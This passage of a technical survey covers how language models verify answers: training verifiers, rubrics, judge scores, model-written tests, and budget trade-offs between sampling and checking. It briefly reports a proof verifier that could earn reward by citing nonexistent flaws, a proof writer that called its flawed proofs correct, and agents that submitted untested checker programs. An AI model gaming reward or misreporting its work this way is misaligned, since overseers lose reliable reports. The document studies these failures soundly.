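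The verdicts can also be used to weight a vote among 16 answers. Each answer counts as one vote plus a bonus proportional to the probability the model gives to "Yes". Over the five benchmarks, this beat plain majority voting by an average of 0.8 points for the larger model and 3.4 for the smaller. The reported MATH-500 scores use whichever of four bonus sizes scored best on those same problems. With the largest of the four, the smaller model scored 91.0%, the same as without verification.

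Writing a verdict took 24% as many tokens as writing a solution for the larger model and 35% for the smaller.

Several other methods change how solving and verifying share the training. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) also rewards solutions and verdicts in the same update. *RL Tango* (2025) trains two separate models side by side and starts with a verifier that is weaker at mathematics than the solver. *LaSeR* (2025) computes a score from the probability the model assigns to one chosen token at the end of its solution, so the model doesn't have to write a separate verdict. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) instead have the model write the solution and the verdict in one pass. This shortens training but removes the fresh session that helps a model treat its work as outside input.

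### A proof verifier and a check on its reasons

All of these methods need an answer key, and a proof doesn't have one. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often declare a proof valid despite obvious logical flaws. They instead used human grades of proofs to build a verifier.

They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write candidate proofs, and had mathematicians grade a sample. A complete, rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof 0. The verifier learned to list the flaws in a proof and then predict its grade. Its reward was one minus the absolute difference between the predicted and actual grades, so predicting 0.5 for a proof graded 0 earned a reward of 0.5.

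The verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while citing flaws that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a "meta-verifier", again from experts' grades, to judge whether the listed problems exist and justify the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades stayed as accurate as before. Because the verifier was trained to raise this score, the true improvement may be smaller. Sound analyses matter even when the grade is already right, because the system uses them to repair proofs.

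The proof writer needed training of its own. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues gave 76% of the reward for the proof's grade and 24% for an accurate, well-founded self-assessment. If the assessment's reasoning gets full marks, the rewards are:

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Grade the writer gives itself | Reward |
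|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The writer always earns more reward for reporting a flaw in its proof than for hiding it, and still more for fixing it. But if the verifier misses a flaw, the writer earns full reward both for the bad proof and for calling it perfect. The verifier therefore has to improve as the writer does.

To produce new training labels, the system analyzes each proof many times and uses the meta-verifier to confirm any problems. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If no analysis finds a real problem, the proof gets a 1, so a flawed proof is labeled perfect when every analysis misses the flaw. This process replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

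The final model writes and verifies proofs with the same weights. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs, analyzed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human.

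For all 20 problems the model fully solved, its proofs had passed all 64 analyses, and on the other four it usually identified the real flaws in its own work. It assessed itself much better than Zhang and colleagues' model did, though 24 problems are a small test and each one used an enormous amount of computation. The scores also don't separate the effect of verification from that of the extra proofs.

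### How much of the weakness training can remove

Models verify their own work poorly largely because of what developers reward. Rewarding only the final answer does little to teach a model to reject its own work, while rewarding correct verdicts makes its verdicts more accurate, even in small models. This need not make the model worse at solving problems. Chen and colleagues alternated between training models to solve problems and training them to verify solutions. Their three models reached average solving accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% when trained on solving alone.

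Training can't remove all verification errors. A model that lacks a fact can't tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one, however strongly its developers reward honest verdicts. Training also needs reliable labels, which are easy to get for mathematics with numerical answers but required expert graders for proofs. Chen, Zhang and Shao and their colleagues all worked on mathematics, and a model's skill at checking proofs is weak evidence of how well it will check a contract or a medical summary, where developers may not have rewarded it for finding its own mistakes.

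## Giving the verifier rubrics, tests and finer scores

Most users can't retrain a verifier, but they can change what they ask it to do. Asking only "is this correct?" often produces lenient verdicts. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) measured this on feedback for 366 incorrect programs written by high school students. The models accepted more than 96% of the valid outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. If a solver is right 60% of the time, a verifier with a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 75% raises accuracy among accepted solutions by only about 6 points.

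Written criteria, separate checks, scores and tests can help a verifier tell right answers from wrong ones. They can also only make it stricter, which lowers both its true positive rate and its false positive rate.

### Written criteria

A rubric lists what an answer must do. For the request "Write exactly three bullet points about Paris. Do not use the word 'travel'," *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives three useful items: there are exactly three bullet points, each is about Paris, and "travel" does not appear.

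Model-written lists of requirements can be flawed in several ways. An invented item, such as whether the response is engaging, makes the verifier reject valid answers, which lowers the TPR. A missing item raises the FPR, because an answer that breaks only that requirement will pass. An item that combines two requirements makes it easy to pass an answer that meets only one.

A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a test where naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on the benchmark JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best result with human-written rubrics was about 85%. On safety questions, judges scored 25% to 30% with their own rubrics and over 90% with human-written ones, which stated when a model should refuse. In both benchmarks the judge picks the better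 of two responses, so the results don't include a TPR or an FPR. They suggest that a person should write, or at least edit, the criteria.

### One requirement at a time

A verifier can also check each requirement separately and accept an answer only if it passes every check. *FineVerify* (2026) does this for search questions with several conditions, where a wrong answer often meets most of them. GPT-5-mini faithfully split all 30 sampled questions into separate requirements, and human reviewers agreed with 114 of its 118 verdicts on individual requirements. In three of the four disagreements, it had failed to find support for a correct answer.

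Small error rates add up over a long list. Suppose each check passes a requirement that is met 97% of the time and one that isn't 20% of the time, independently of the others:

| Requirements | Correct answers accepted | Accepted with one requirement unmet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 20% |
| 4 | 89% | 18% |
| 8 | 78% | 16% |
| 15 | 63% | 13% |

A longer list doesn't improve precision against these wrong answers, because the ratio of the two rates is the same in every row. It only discards more correct answers. But leaving out a real requirement is worse, because an answer that breaks only that requirement passes as often as a correct answer.

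Checking every step of a proof has a similar drawback. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a strict verifier accepted 8 of 11 valid proofs. It rejected one because the stated condition on a matrix allowed zeros on the diagonal, which would have made a later division impossible. A human expert had assumed that such matrices have no zeros there. The verifier gave the same verdicts in all three trials, so rerunning it would not have revealed the problem.

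### How frontier models misjudge single requirements

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 such checks. Each check pairs one requirement with either a research report or a record of a coding agent's session, and human annotators had labeled whether the requirement was met. The reports averaged about 7,000 tokens and the session records about 49,000.

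Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest balanced accuracy on research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 had the highest on coding sessions, at 89.4%. The human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% respectively against the final labels, so the best models were about as reliable as the annotators. Real rubrics are probably harder, because the benchmark leaves out requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

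Peng and colleagues read through the frontier models' mistakes and found two main types. In "partial satisfaction", the model accepts partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement, which raises the FPR. In one example, a coding assistant had a hidden instruction never to reveal passwords or to mention that rule. It refused to reveal a key but cited the rule as its reason. The judge had to decide whether the assistant had kept its instructions hidden, and passed it because it had protected the key. In "requirement expansion", the model demands something the rubric doesn't ask for, such as particular wording, which lowers the TPR.

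The same model could be strict in one domain and lenient in the other:

| Model | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | lenient | strict |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | lenient | lenient |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | strict | lenient |

A model's strictness on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to its strictness on another. The three models' mistakes overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding, so most of the errors came from the particular model rather than from requirements that were hard for all three.

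Peng and colleagues also tried different instructions on a fifth of the benchmark. Demanding explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding sessions by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. That sample has only about 170 coding checks, so smaller changes could be chance. Checking four or five requirements in one call saved money but lowered every tested model's score on coding sessions, often by more than 10 points. It made little difference on research reports.

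### Scores instead of yes or no

A yes-or-no verdict hides how confident the model is. *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, by Kwok, Li and colleagues at Stanford, UC Berkeley and Nvidia, recovers that information from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible grade. The verifier reads two attempts at a task and grades both on a 20-level scale. The system then computes each attempt's expected grade:

score = sum over all grades of (probability of the grade × value of the grade)

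Suppose two attempts are graded on a scale from 1 to 5. The first gets a 4 with probability 60% and a 5 with probability 40%, and the second gets a 4 with probability 90% and a 5 with probability 10%. An ordinary judge that reports the most likely grade gives both a 4, but their expected grades are 4.4 and 4.1.

The system averages these scores over repeated calls and over separate criteria. For coding agents, the criteria are whether the attempt meets all the requirements, whether its output matches the expected format, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a successful attempt above a failed one on Terminal-Bench V2:

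| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score levels, from 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repeated calls, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Criteria, from 1 to 3 | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

Some of this improvement comes only from breaking ties. The ordinary judge tied on 26.7% of pairs. These ties count as failures, although random guessing would get half of them right. In another test, GPT-5.5's whole-number scores ranked 74.9% of pairs correctly and tied on 10.9%. GPT-5.5's probabilities aren't available, so Kwok and colleagues gave its reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and computed expected grades from that model's probabilities. This raised accuracy to 80.1%, slightly less than the 80.4% expected from breaking the ties at random.

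Finer scores added information in a case study that compared the same two attempts 100 times. The ordinary judge favored the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times, so breaking ties by coin toss would give 56 correct choices on average. The 20-level score favored the correct attempt 77 times, but it favored the wrong one the other 23 times, which the ordinary judge never did.

When the system chose among several attempts at each task, it beat the average single attempt on all three agent benchmarks:

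| Benchmark | Attempts | Single attempt | Chosen attempt | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 1 each by 3 models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |
| MedAgentBench | 5 by Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2% | 73.3% | – |

These gains are modest. Terminal-Bench V2 has 89 tasks, so 3.4 points is about three tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 alone scored 76.8%, so choosing among three models gained only 1.4 points over always using the best one. The gains are still notable because the verifier on both coding benchmarks was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model than the solvers. The largest improvement came on pairs of robot videos, where the verifier judged which robot had made more progress. The full method reached 87.4%, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary judge using the same model.

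All these tests rank attempts, so they don't give a TPR or an FPR. A filter can also use scores, by accepting only answers that reach a passing score. Raising the passing score lowers both rates. But in this method, each grade may depend on the attempt shown beside it, so a filter should score answers one at a time and use labeled examples to set the passing score.

### When one objection is enough

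Repeating a yes-or-no question and taking the majority verdict removes only the errors that vary from call to call. Peng and colleagues got most of the benefit from three to five votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model, so extra votes added almost no information. The correlations were about 0.7 for MiniMax models.

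*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) instead rejects a proof if any one of several passes finds an error. This worked on competition proofs where majority voting barely helped. Suppose a single pass finds the error in a flawed proof 30% of the time and raises a false alarm on a correct proof 5% of the time. With independent passes, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | TPR | FPR |
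|---|---|---|
| One pass | 95% | 70% |
| Majority of five passes | over 99% | 84% |
| Any objection in five passes rejects | 77% | 17% |

Majority voting makes the verifier more lenient here because most passes miss the error. Rejecting a proof when any pass flags an error catches far more errors but also rejects almost a quarter of the correct proofs. Real passes are correlated, so both effects would be smaller.

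Prompts that tell the verifier to search for errors have a similar drawback. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, verifiers given such prompts wrongly flagged up to 37.3% of correct proofs. The paper combines several specialized prompts to lower that rate.

### Tests written by a model

A model can write tests for code and other work that a computer can check. Running these tests requires a working environment for each task, as *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) points out. Verifiers that only read the work don't need one, but *R2E-Gym* (2025) found that the solver's explanations could mislead them. It also found that model-written tests often failed to separate good patches from bad ones, and that on a few problems up to 10% of the tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

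*VerifierBench*, by Yin, Chen and colleagues, gives an agent a task's instructions and environment and asks for a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects the rest. It then runs the program on hidden solutions, 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid across 222 tasks. The valid ones include unusual approaches that the task permits, and the invalid ones include deliberate attempts to trick the check. The score is

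normalized balanced accuracy = TPR + true negative rate − 100

with both rates in percent and averaged over tasks. If every program returns a verdict, this equals TPR − FPR, the difference that determines whether verifier gain is positive. Accepting everything, rejecting everything and tossing a coin all score 0, and a perfect verifier scores 100.

GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first of the 19 models, scored 62.1, with a true positive rate of 67.4% and a true negative rate of 94.6%. Like the other 18, it rejected valid solutions more often than it accepted invalid ones, but a strict verifier can still be a good filter. If a solver is right 60% of the time, a verifier with Astra's average rates would accept about 43 of every 100 answers, and about 95% of those accepted would be correct.

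The average is misleading, though, because the false rejections were concentrated in a minority of tasks. In a separate batch of 222 programs by Astra, 75 (about a third) rejected every solution, and these accounted for 94% of all false rejections. The published averages imply that the other 147 were good verifiers, accepting about 97% of valid solutions and rejecting about 92% of invalid ones. Resampling can't help with the 75, since they never accept an answer.

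Yin and colleagues traced some of the rejections to requirements that the task never stated. In a banking task, the program's list of permitted tools omitted a harmless lookup, so the program rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that lookup. In a shopping task, a list of keywords for office items omitted headphones. The agents had tested their programs, but of the 16 examined in detail, they had tried eight only on solutions that the program's faulty check allowed. The other eight had never accepted a complete valid solution during testing, and the agents submitted them anyway.

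More reasoning effort changed Astra's score by about a point at most. The software that ran the model had a larger effect. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 54.0 to 66.2 when it ran in Claude Code instead of the common framework, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in Codex. Results also depended on the kind of task. Eight models were better at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones when the program had to judge an agent's function calls. The average TPR was only 28% when the program had to judge the state an agent left a system in, such as a customer's order.

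Carefully built benchmarks also tend to be too strict. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) audited its own tests for software rebuilt by coding agents and found 28 defects. Of these, 24 caused the tests to reject correct work and 2 caused them to accept incorrect work.

### Judging an answer and listing all acceptable ones

A judge assesses only the answer in front of it, but a test must allow for every acceptable answer in advance. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two abilities in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They gave models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and had them either judge the words one at a time or list all the words that fit. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 0.77 when judging and 0.48 when listing. Smaller Qwen2.5 models scored at least 0.98 when they could write the rule as a short program, so they understood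 the rule but failed to apply it to a whole list at once. GPT-5.1 listed the words almost perfectly with reasoning turned on.

The gap was large for code too. Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters judged programs with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90, but the test suites they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs while rejecting at least 94% of wrong ones. Reasoning helped less here than with the word lists. On 80 problems, it raised the share of correct programs accepted by Claude Opus 4.8's tests from 49% to 79%, but it did not raise the share for GPT-5.1's tests.

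Incomplete lists probably explain failures such as the missing lookup tool and the missing headphones, but they don't explain most of the failures in code. In one set of 164 test suites, 70% ran properly but rejected a known-correct program, usually because the model had worked out the wrong expected output. Writing a test means solving the problem for each test input, so a model's tests can contain the same kinds of mistakes as its answers.

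A missing item is also hard to spot in review. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, models flagged keys containing an extra, wrong item 30 percentage points more often than clean keys. They flagged keys missing a correct item only 9 points more often than clean keys, a difference that could be chance.

Running tests on a known-correct program is a better way to check them than reading them. Discarding every suite that rejected such a program cut the share of correct programs rejected from 58–92% to 5% or less. Only 5–39% of the suites survived, but replacing wrong expected outputs with the correct program's outputs repaired many of the others. This made 3 to 11 times as many suites usable, and the repaired suites still rejected about 94% or more of wrong programs. The correct programs came from Qwen models, and false rejections rose to 6–16% on programs from other model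 families. The method also requires a correct program, which is often what the user is trying to get.

### Choosing by which error costs more

Prompted judges tend to accept wrong answers that look plausible because they accept an answer unless they find a fault, while model-written tests tend to reject correct answers that the model writing them didn't anticipate. There are exceptions, such as the deployed judge for educational AI described in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which mainly suffered from too many false alarms.

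The table compares an invented lenient judge (TPR 95%, FPR 75%) with an invented strict test (TPR 65%, FPR 5%) on 1,000 answers:

| Solver accuracy | Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | none | 200 | 0 |
| 80% | lenient judge | 150 | 40 |
| 80% | strict test | 10 | 280 |
| 90% | none | 100 | 0 |
| 90% | lenient judge | 75 | 45 |
| 90% | strict test | 5 | 315 |

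With the 80% solver, replacing the judge with the test prevents 140 false acceptances but adds 240 false rejections, so it is worthwhile if a false acceptance is more than 1.7 times as harmful as a false rejection. With the 90% solver, a false acceptance has to be more than 3.9 times as harmful. Using no verifier does the least harm if a false acceptance is less than 0.8 times as harmful as a false rejection with the 80% solver, or less than 1.8 times with the 90% solver.

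In practice, the choice can go like this:

1. Estimate what a false acceptance and a false rejection each cost.
2. If false acceptances cost more, use tests where the answer can be run. Elsewhere, check each requirement separately and reject on any failure. If false rejections cost more, use a judge with a short list of stated requirements and tell it to accept equivalent wording. If the system must always return one of several attempts, use scores.
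3. Trace every criterion and test back to something the task says, and delete those with no basis in it.
4. Try the verifier on several correct answers that differ in form, and on some wrong ones. Repair or discard a test that rejects correct answers.
5. Measure false acceptances and false rejections for each criterion as well as overall, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends. One bad criterion can cause most of the rejections.
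6. Once the verifier is in use, look for tasks on which it rejects everything, and for different solvers failing a check in the same way. In the audit of rebuilt software, three models produced identical logs that disagreed with the reference, and the reference was wrong.

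## Dividing a budget between samples and verification

A fixed budget can buy more answers from the solver or more verdicts on each answer. Iyengar derives a formula for what each purchase achieves on a single problem. If p is the solver's chance of answering the problem correctly, then an answer is both correct and accepted with probability a, and accepted at all with probability s:

a = p × TPR

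s = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

The solver writes N answers, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. If the verifier rejects all N, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. The chance of success is then

success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor that depends on N is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and a/s is the verifier's precision. Sampling more answers raises only the first factor, so the chance of success can never exceed a/s.

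Suppose the solver is right 30% of the time and the verifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%. Then a is 0.27, s is 0.41 and the ceiling is 66%:

| Answers | Coverage | Submits a correct answer | Submits a wrong answer | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 14% | 59% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| 4 | 76% | 58% | 30% | 12% |
| 8 | 94% | 65% | 34% | 1% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 66% | 34% | 0% |

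With one answer, the verifier lowers success from 30% to 27%, because it rejects a tenth of the correct answers and the solver gets no second attempt. The same thing happened on SWE-Bench Verified, where filtering a single attempt cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. With one attempt, success equals p × TPR, so the verifier must have accepted about 77% of the correct patches.

How strict the verifier should be depends on how many answers the budget allows. A stricter verifier with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 5% has a ceiling of 84% on the same problem. It reaches 52% with four answers, compared with 58% for the lenient verifier, but 72% with eight, compared with 65%. On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar's planning method similarly selected no verifier for one attempt, a lenient passing score for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

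If the verifier gives scores, the system can instead submit the highest-scoring answer, so it always submits something. On SWE-Bench Verified, this beat the best fixed passing score by 1.8 points with one attempt and 4.4 points with 16. Results on two other benchmarks were mixed. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a set of verifiers reached 86% to 93%, against about 81% for choosing among answers that an LLM judge accepted. On GPQA, the same combined score reached only 43%, worse than a single judge call.

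The formula treats a wrong submission and a blank as equally bad. In the table, every additional submission is correct 66% of the time, so more attempts are worthwhile as long as a wrong answer does less than 1.9 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Above that ratio, the system shouldn't answer at all. On a real workload, extra attempts stop being worthwhile sooner because, as Stroebl and colleagues found, later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where precision is lower.

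### Stopping at the first accepted answer

When the verifier only accepts or rejects, all accepted answers are equally likely to be correct, so the system can stop at the first one instead of collecting several and picking among them. With a limit of eight answers, the system in the example then generates only 2.4 on average and still succeeds 65% of the time.

Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, using measured error rates. Stopping at the first accepted program saved 5% to 25% of the budget with about the same success rate. Using the saved budget on problems that still had no accepted program raised the success rate by 0.56 points on average. The gain is small because the solvers almost never solve most of these problems.

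The calculation assumes that the answers to a problem are independent once its difficulty is known. If a solver keeps writing nearly the same wrong answer, this assumption fails, and extra attempts help less than the formula predicts.

### Taking a majority vote over verdicts

The ceiling depends on the ratio of FPR to TPR, which repeated verdicts can change. According to Iyengar's condition, taking the majority of several verdicts on each answer raises the ceiling only if it multiplies the acceptance rate of correct answers (TPR) by a larger factor than that of wrong answers (FPR).

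A majority vote amplifies whatever most calls say about an answer. In an example from Iyengar's appendix, the solver is right 40% of the time. The verifier accepts 60% of the wrong answers in three calls out of four, and the rest in one call out of twenty, for an average FPR of 47%. With many votes, the convincing wrong answers nearly always pass and the others nearly never do, so the FPR rises to 60%. Whether that does any harm depends on the correct answers:

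| How the verifier treats correct answers | TPR, one call → many | FPR, one call → many | Ceiling, one call → many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of them every time and 10% never | 90% → 90% | 47% → 60% | 56% → 50% |
| Accepts each one in 60% of calls | 60% → 100% | 47% → 60% | 46% → 53% |

In both rows, voting multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by about 1.28. In the first row, the acceptance rate of correct answers doesn't change, so the ceiling falls. In the second, it increases by a factor of 1.67, so the ceiling rises even though more wrong answers pass.

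Iyengar compared a single call with a majority vote over nine, with each call going to one of eight LLM judges at random. On MATH-500, the majority vote accepted 95.5% of correct answers, up from 93.1% with one call, and 53.4% of wrong ones, up from 50.7%. Acceptance therefore grew by a larger factor for wrong answers (1.05) than for correct ones (1.03). The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average hardly changed, and success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

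On GPQA, the majority vote accepted 7% more of the correct answers and 25% fewer of the wrong ones than a single call did. Success rose by 1.2 points with four answers per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. Gains predicted from pooled error rates were at least twice as large, so a team that relied on those predictions would request too many verdicts.

The comparison also holds the number of answers fixed, even though each verdict uses some of the budget. Iyengar counted a judge call the same as an answer, so an answer with nine verdicts used five times as much of the budget as an answer with one. Averaged over budgets, always using nine verdicts per answer scored 3.8 points below the best possible choice on GPQA, where nine verdicts help, and 1.7 points below it on MATH-500.

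### Requiring every check to pass

Another way to combine verdicts is to accept an answer only if it passes all of several checks. If the checks err independently, the share of wrong answers that get through falls exponentially with the number of checks. Suppose half the answers are correct, every correct answer passes, and each check lets through 30% of the wrong ones. Five checks would let through 0.3^5, or 0.24%, of the wrong answers, and 99.8% of the accepted answers would be correct.

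Han's *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, from July 2026, models what happens when the checks share blind spots. Each wrong answer has its own chance α of passing a check. The share of wrong answers that pass k checks is the average of α^k over all wrong answers, which is larger than the average α raised to the power k. Among accepted answers, the share that are correct is

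p / (p + (1 − p) × average of α^k)

The reason is that each check removes mostly the errors that are easy to catch. Han's example has an average α of 30% and a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer. The first check lets through 30% of the wrong answers, but the second lets through 51% of those that remain, the third 62%, the fourth 69% and the fifth 74%:

| Checks passed | Correct, if checks are independent | Correct, with a correlation of 0.3 |
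|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, the real error rate is about 20 times what it would be if the checks were independent. Testing a single check can't reveal this, because the two rates are the same in the first row.

If some wrong answers always pass, more checks won't catch them. In this example, if one wrong answer in ten always passes, accuracy can't exceed 91%.

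Checks also reject some correct answers. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts 67% of correct answers on average, and the rate again varies from answer to answer. Accuracy among accepted answers rises from 69.0% with one check to 78.7% with five, then falls to 62.3% with 20. Running too many checks lowers accuracy because correct answers that pass every time are rarer in this example than wrong ones that do. Even five checks, the best number here, discard 82% of the correct answers.

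All of this is theory. Han tested the estimation method only on simulated verdicts, so a real system's correlation has to be measured. Two verdicts on each wrong answer are enough for a first estimate:

correlation = (share passing both − FPR²) / (FPR × (1 − FPR))

If two checks each accept 30% of the wrong answers and 15.3% pass both, the correlation between their errors is (0.153 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.3. Real correlations can be much higher. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated a correlation of about 0.95 for repeated votes by a Qwen3 model. At that level, the second check would stop only about 3.5% of the wrong answers that passed the first.

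Finding out whether some errors always pass takes far more verdicts. In Han's simulation, five verdicts per answer were hardly enough to distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but fifty were enough. The difference matters because only errors that always pass cap accuracy, at 91% in this simulation.

### Panels of different judges

Repeated verdicts should have more independent errors if they come from different models. Kohli measured the size of this effect with nine judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, from seven model families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, Kohli used the majority label from 100 human annotators as the correct answer.

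Kohli converts the correlation between the judges' errors into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Five judges already provide 1.96, and an unlimited number would provide only 2.6.

Mixing model families helped little, because errors by judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than errors by judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs all crossed families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated pair. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more correlated and reduced the nine judges to 1.94 effective votes.

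The panel also did no better than its best member, except by an insignificant 0.2 points on one dataset:

| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better response) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Finding the best judge takes labels, though, and Kohli picked it on the same questions that produced its score. Without labels, the alternative to the panel is a judge picked at random. On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, and the panel beat that by more than 4 points. A panel therefore protects against picking a bad judge, but a small labelled test does the same with eight fewer calls per answer.

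Established methods for weighting the panel's votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and what independent judges would have achieved, even when the methods used the correct labels to set the weights.

Agreement among the judges still gives some indication of whether the panel is right. On MNLI, the panel was right on 90.9% of the pairs where all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of the others. But its 9.1% error rate on unanimous pairs is far above the 0.02% expected from independent judges, so unanimity doesn't justify skipping human review where mistakes would have serious consequences.

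Some of the shared errors on sentence pairs may be disagreements with a debatable human majority, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs that divided the annotators. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judges had only 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, where the labels don't depend on a human vote. None of the four tasks asks whether a worked solution is correct, so the figure of two effective votes may not carry over to verifying mathematics or code.

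### Another answer or another verdict

Money spent on verdicts could instead buy more answers. The formula shows how the trade-off depends on the budget and on how correlated the verdicts are. The following table uses the solver and verifier from the start of this section and assumes that an answer and a verdict each cost one unit:

| Budget | Verdicts per answer | Answers | Success if verdicts are independent | Success if every verdict repeats the first |
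|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 6 | 63% | 63% |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 59% | 52% |
| 12 | 5 | 2 | 49% | 43% |
| 48 | 1 | 24 | 66% | 66% |
| 48 | 3 | 12 | 80% | 66% |
| 48 | 5 | 8 | 85% | 65% |
| 48 | 9 | 4 | 74% | 58% |

With the small budget, one verdict per answer is best even if the verdicts are independent, because the samples must first include a correct answer. With the larger budget, five independent verdicts per answer are worthwhile, but repeated ones still waste compute. Real verdicts are partly independent, so they fall between the two columns.

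A system can also choose among the solver's answers without further model calls, by submitting the most common one. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a verifier beats this majority vote. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote solutions to 128 problems from MATH, and a copy trained to verify judged each solution up to 32 times. The system then chose the solution with the highest average verdict.

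With the same number of solutions, the verifier looked clearly better, and it matched the majority vote with a quarter as many. But a verdict took about twice as many tokens as a solution, so one solution with 32 verdicts cost as much as 65 solutions. Counting everything, the verifier needed 8 times the computation to match the majority vote. Similar results held elsewhere:

| Model and task | Extra computation to match the majority vote | Extra computation for the gain | Gain |
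|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | almost double |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

A gain of 3.8% on 128 problems is about five problems, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain. The compute needed to match the majority vote is the more useful result. The vote stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and only the gains beyond that point required verification.

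Verification helped most on hard problems, where it improved on the majority vote by up to 30% in relative terms, probably because a correct answer that appears in only a few solutions loses a majority vote but can still get the highest score from a verifier. The trained verifier needed as little as a sixteenth of the computation that the same model needed when only prompted, so an even stronger verifier could be worthwhile at much smaller budgets.

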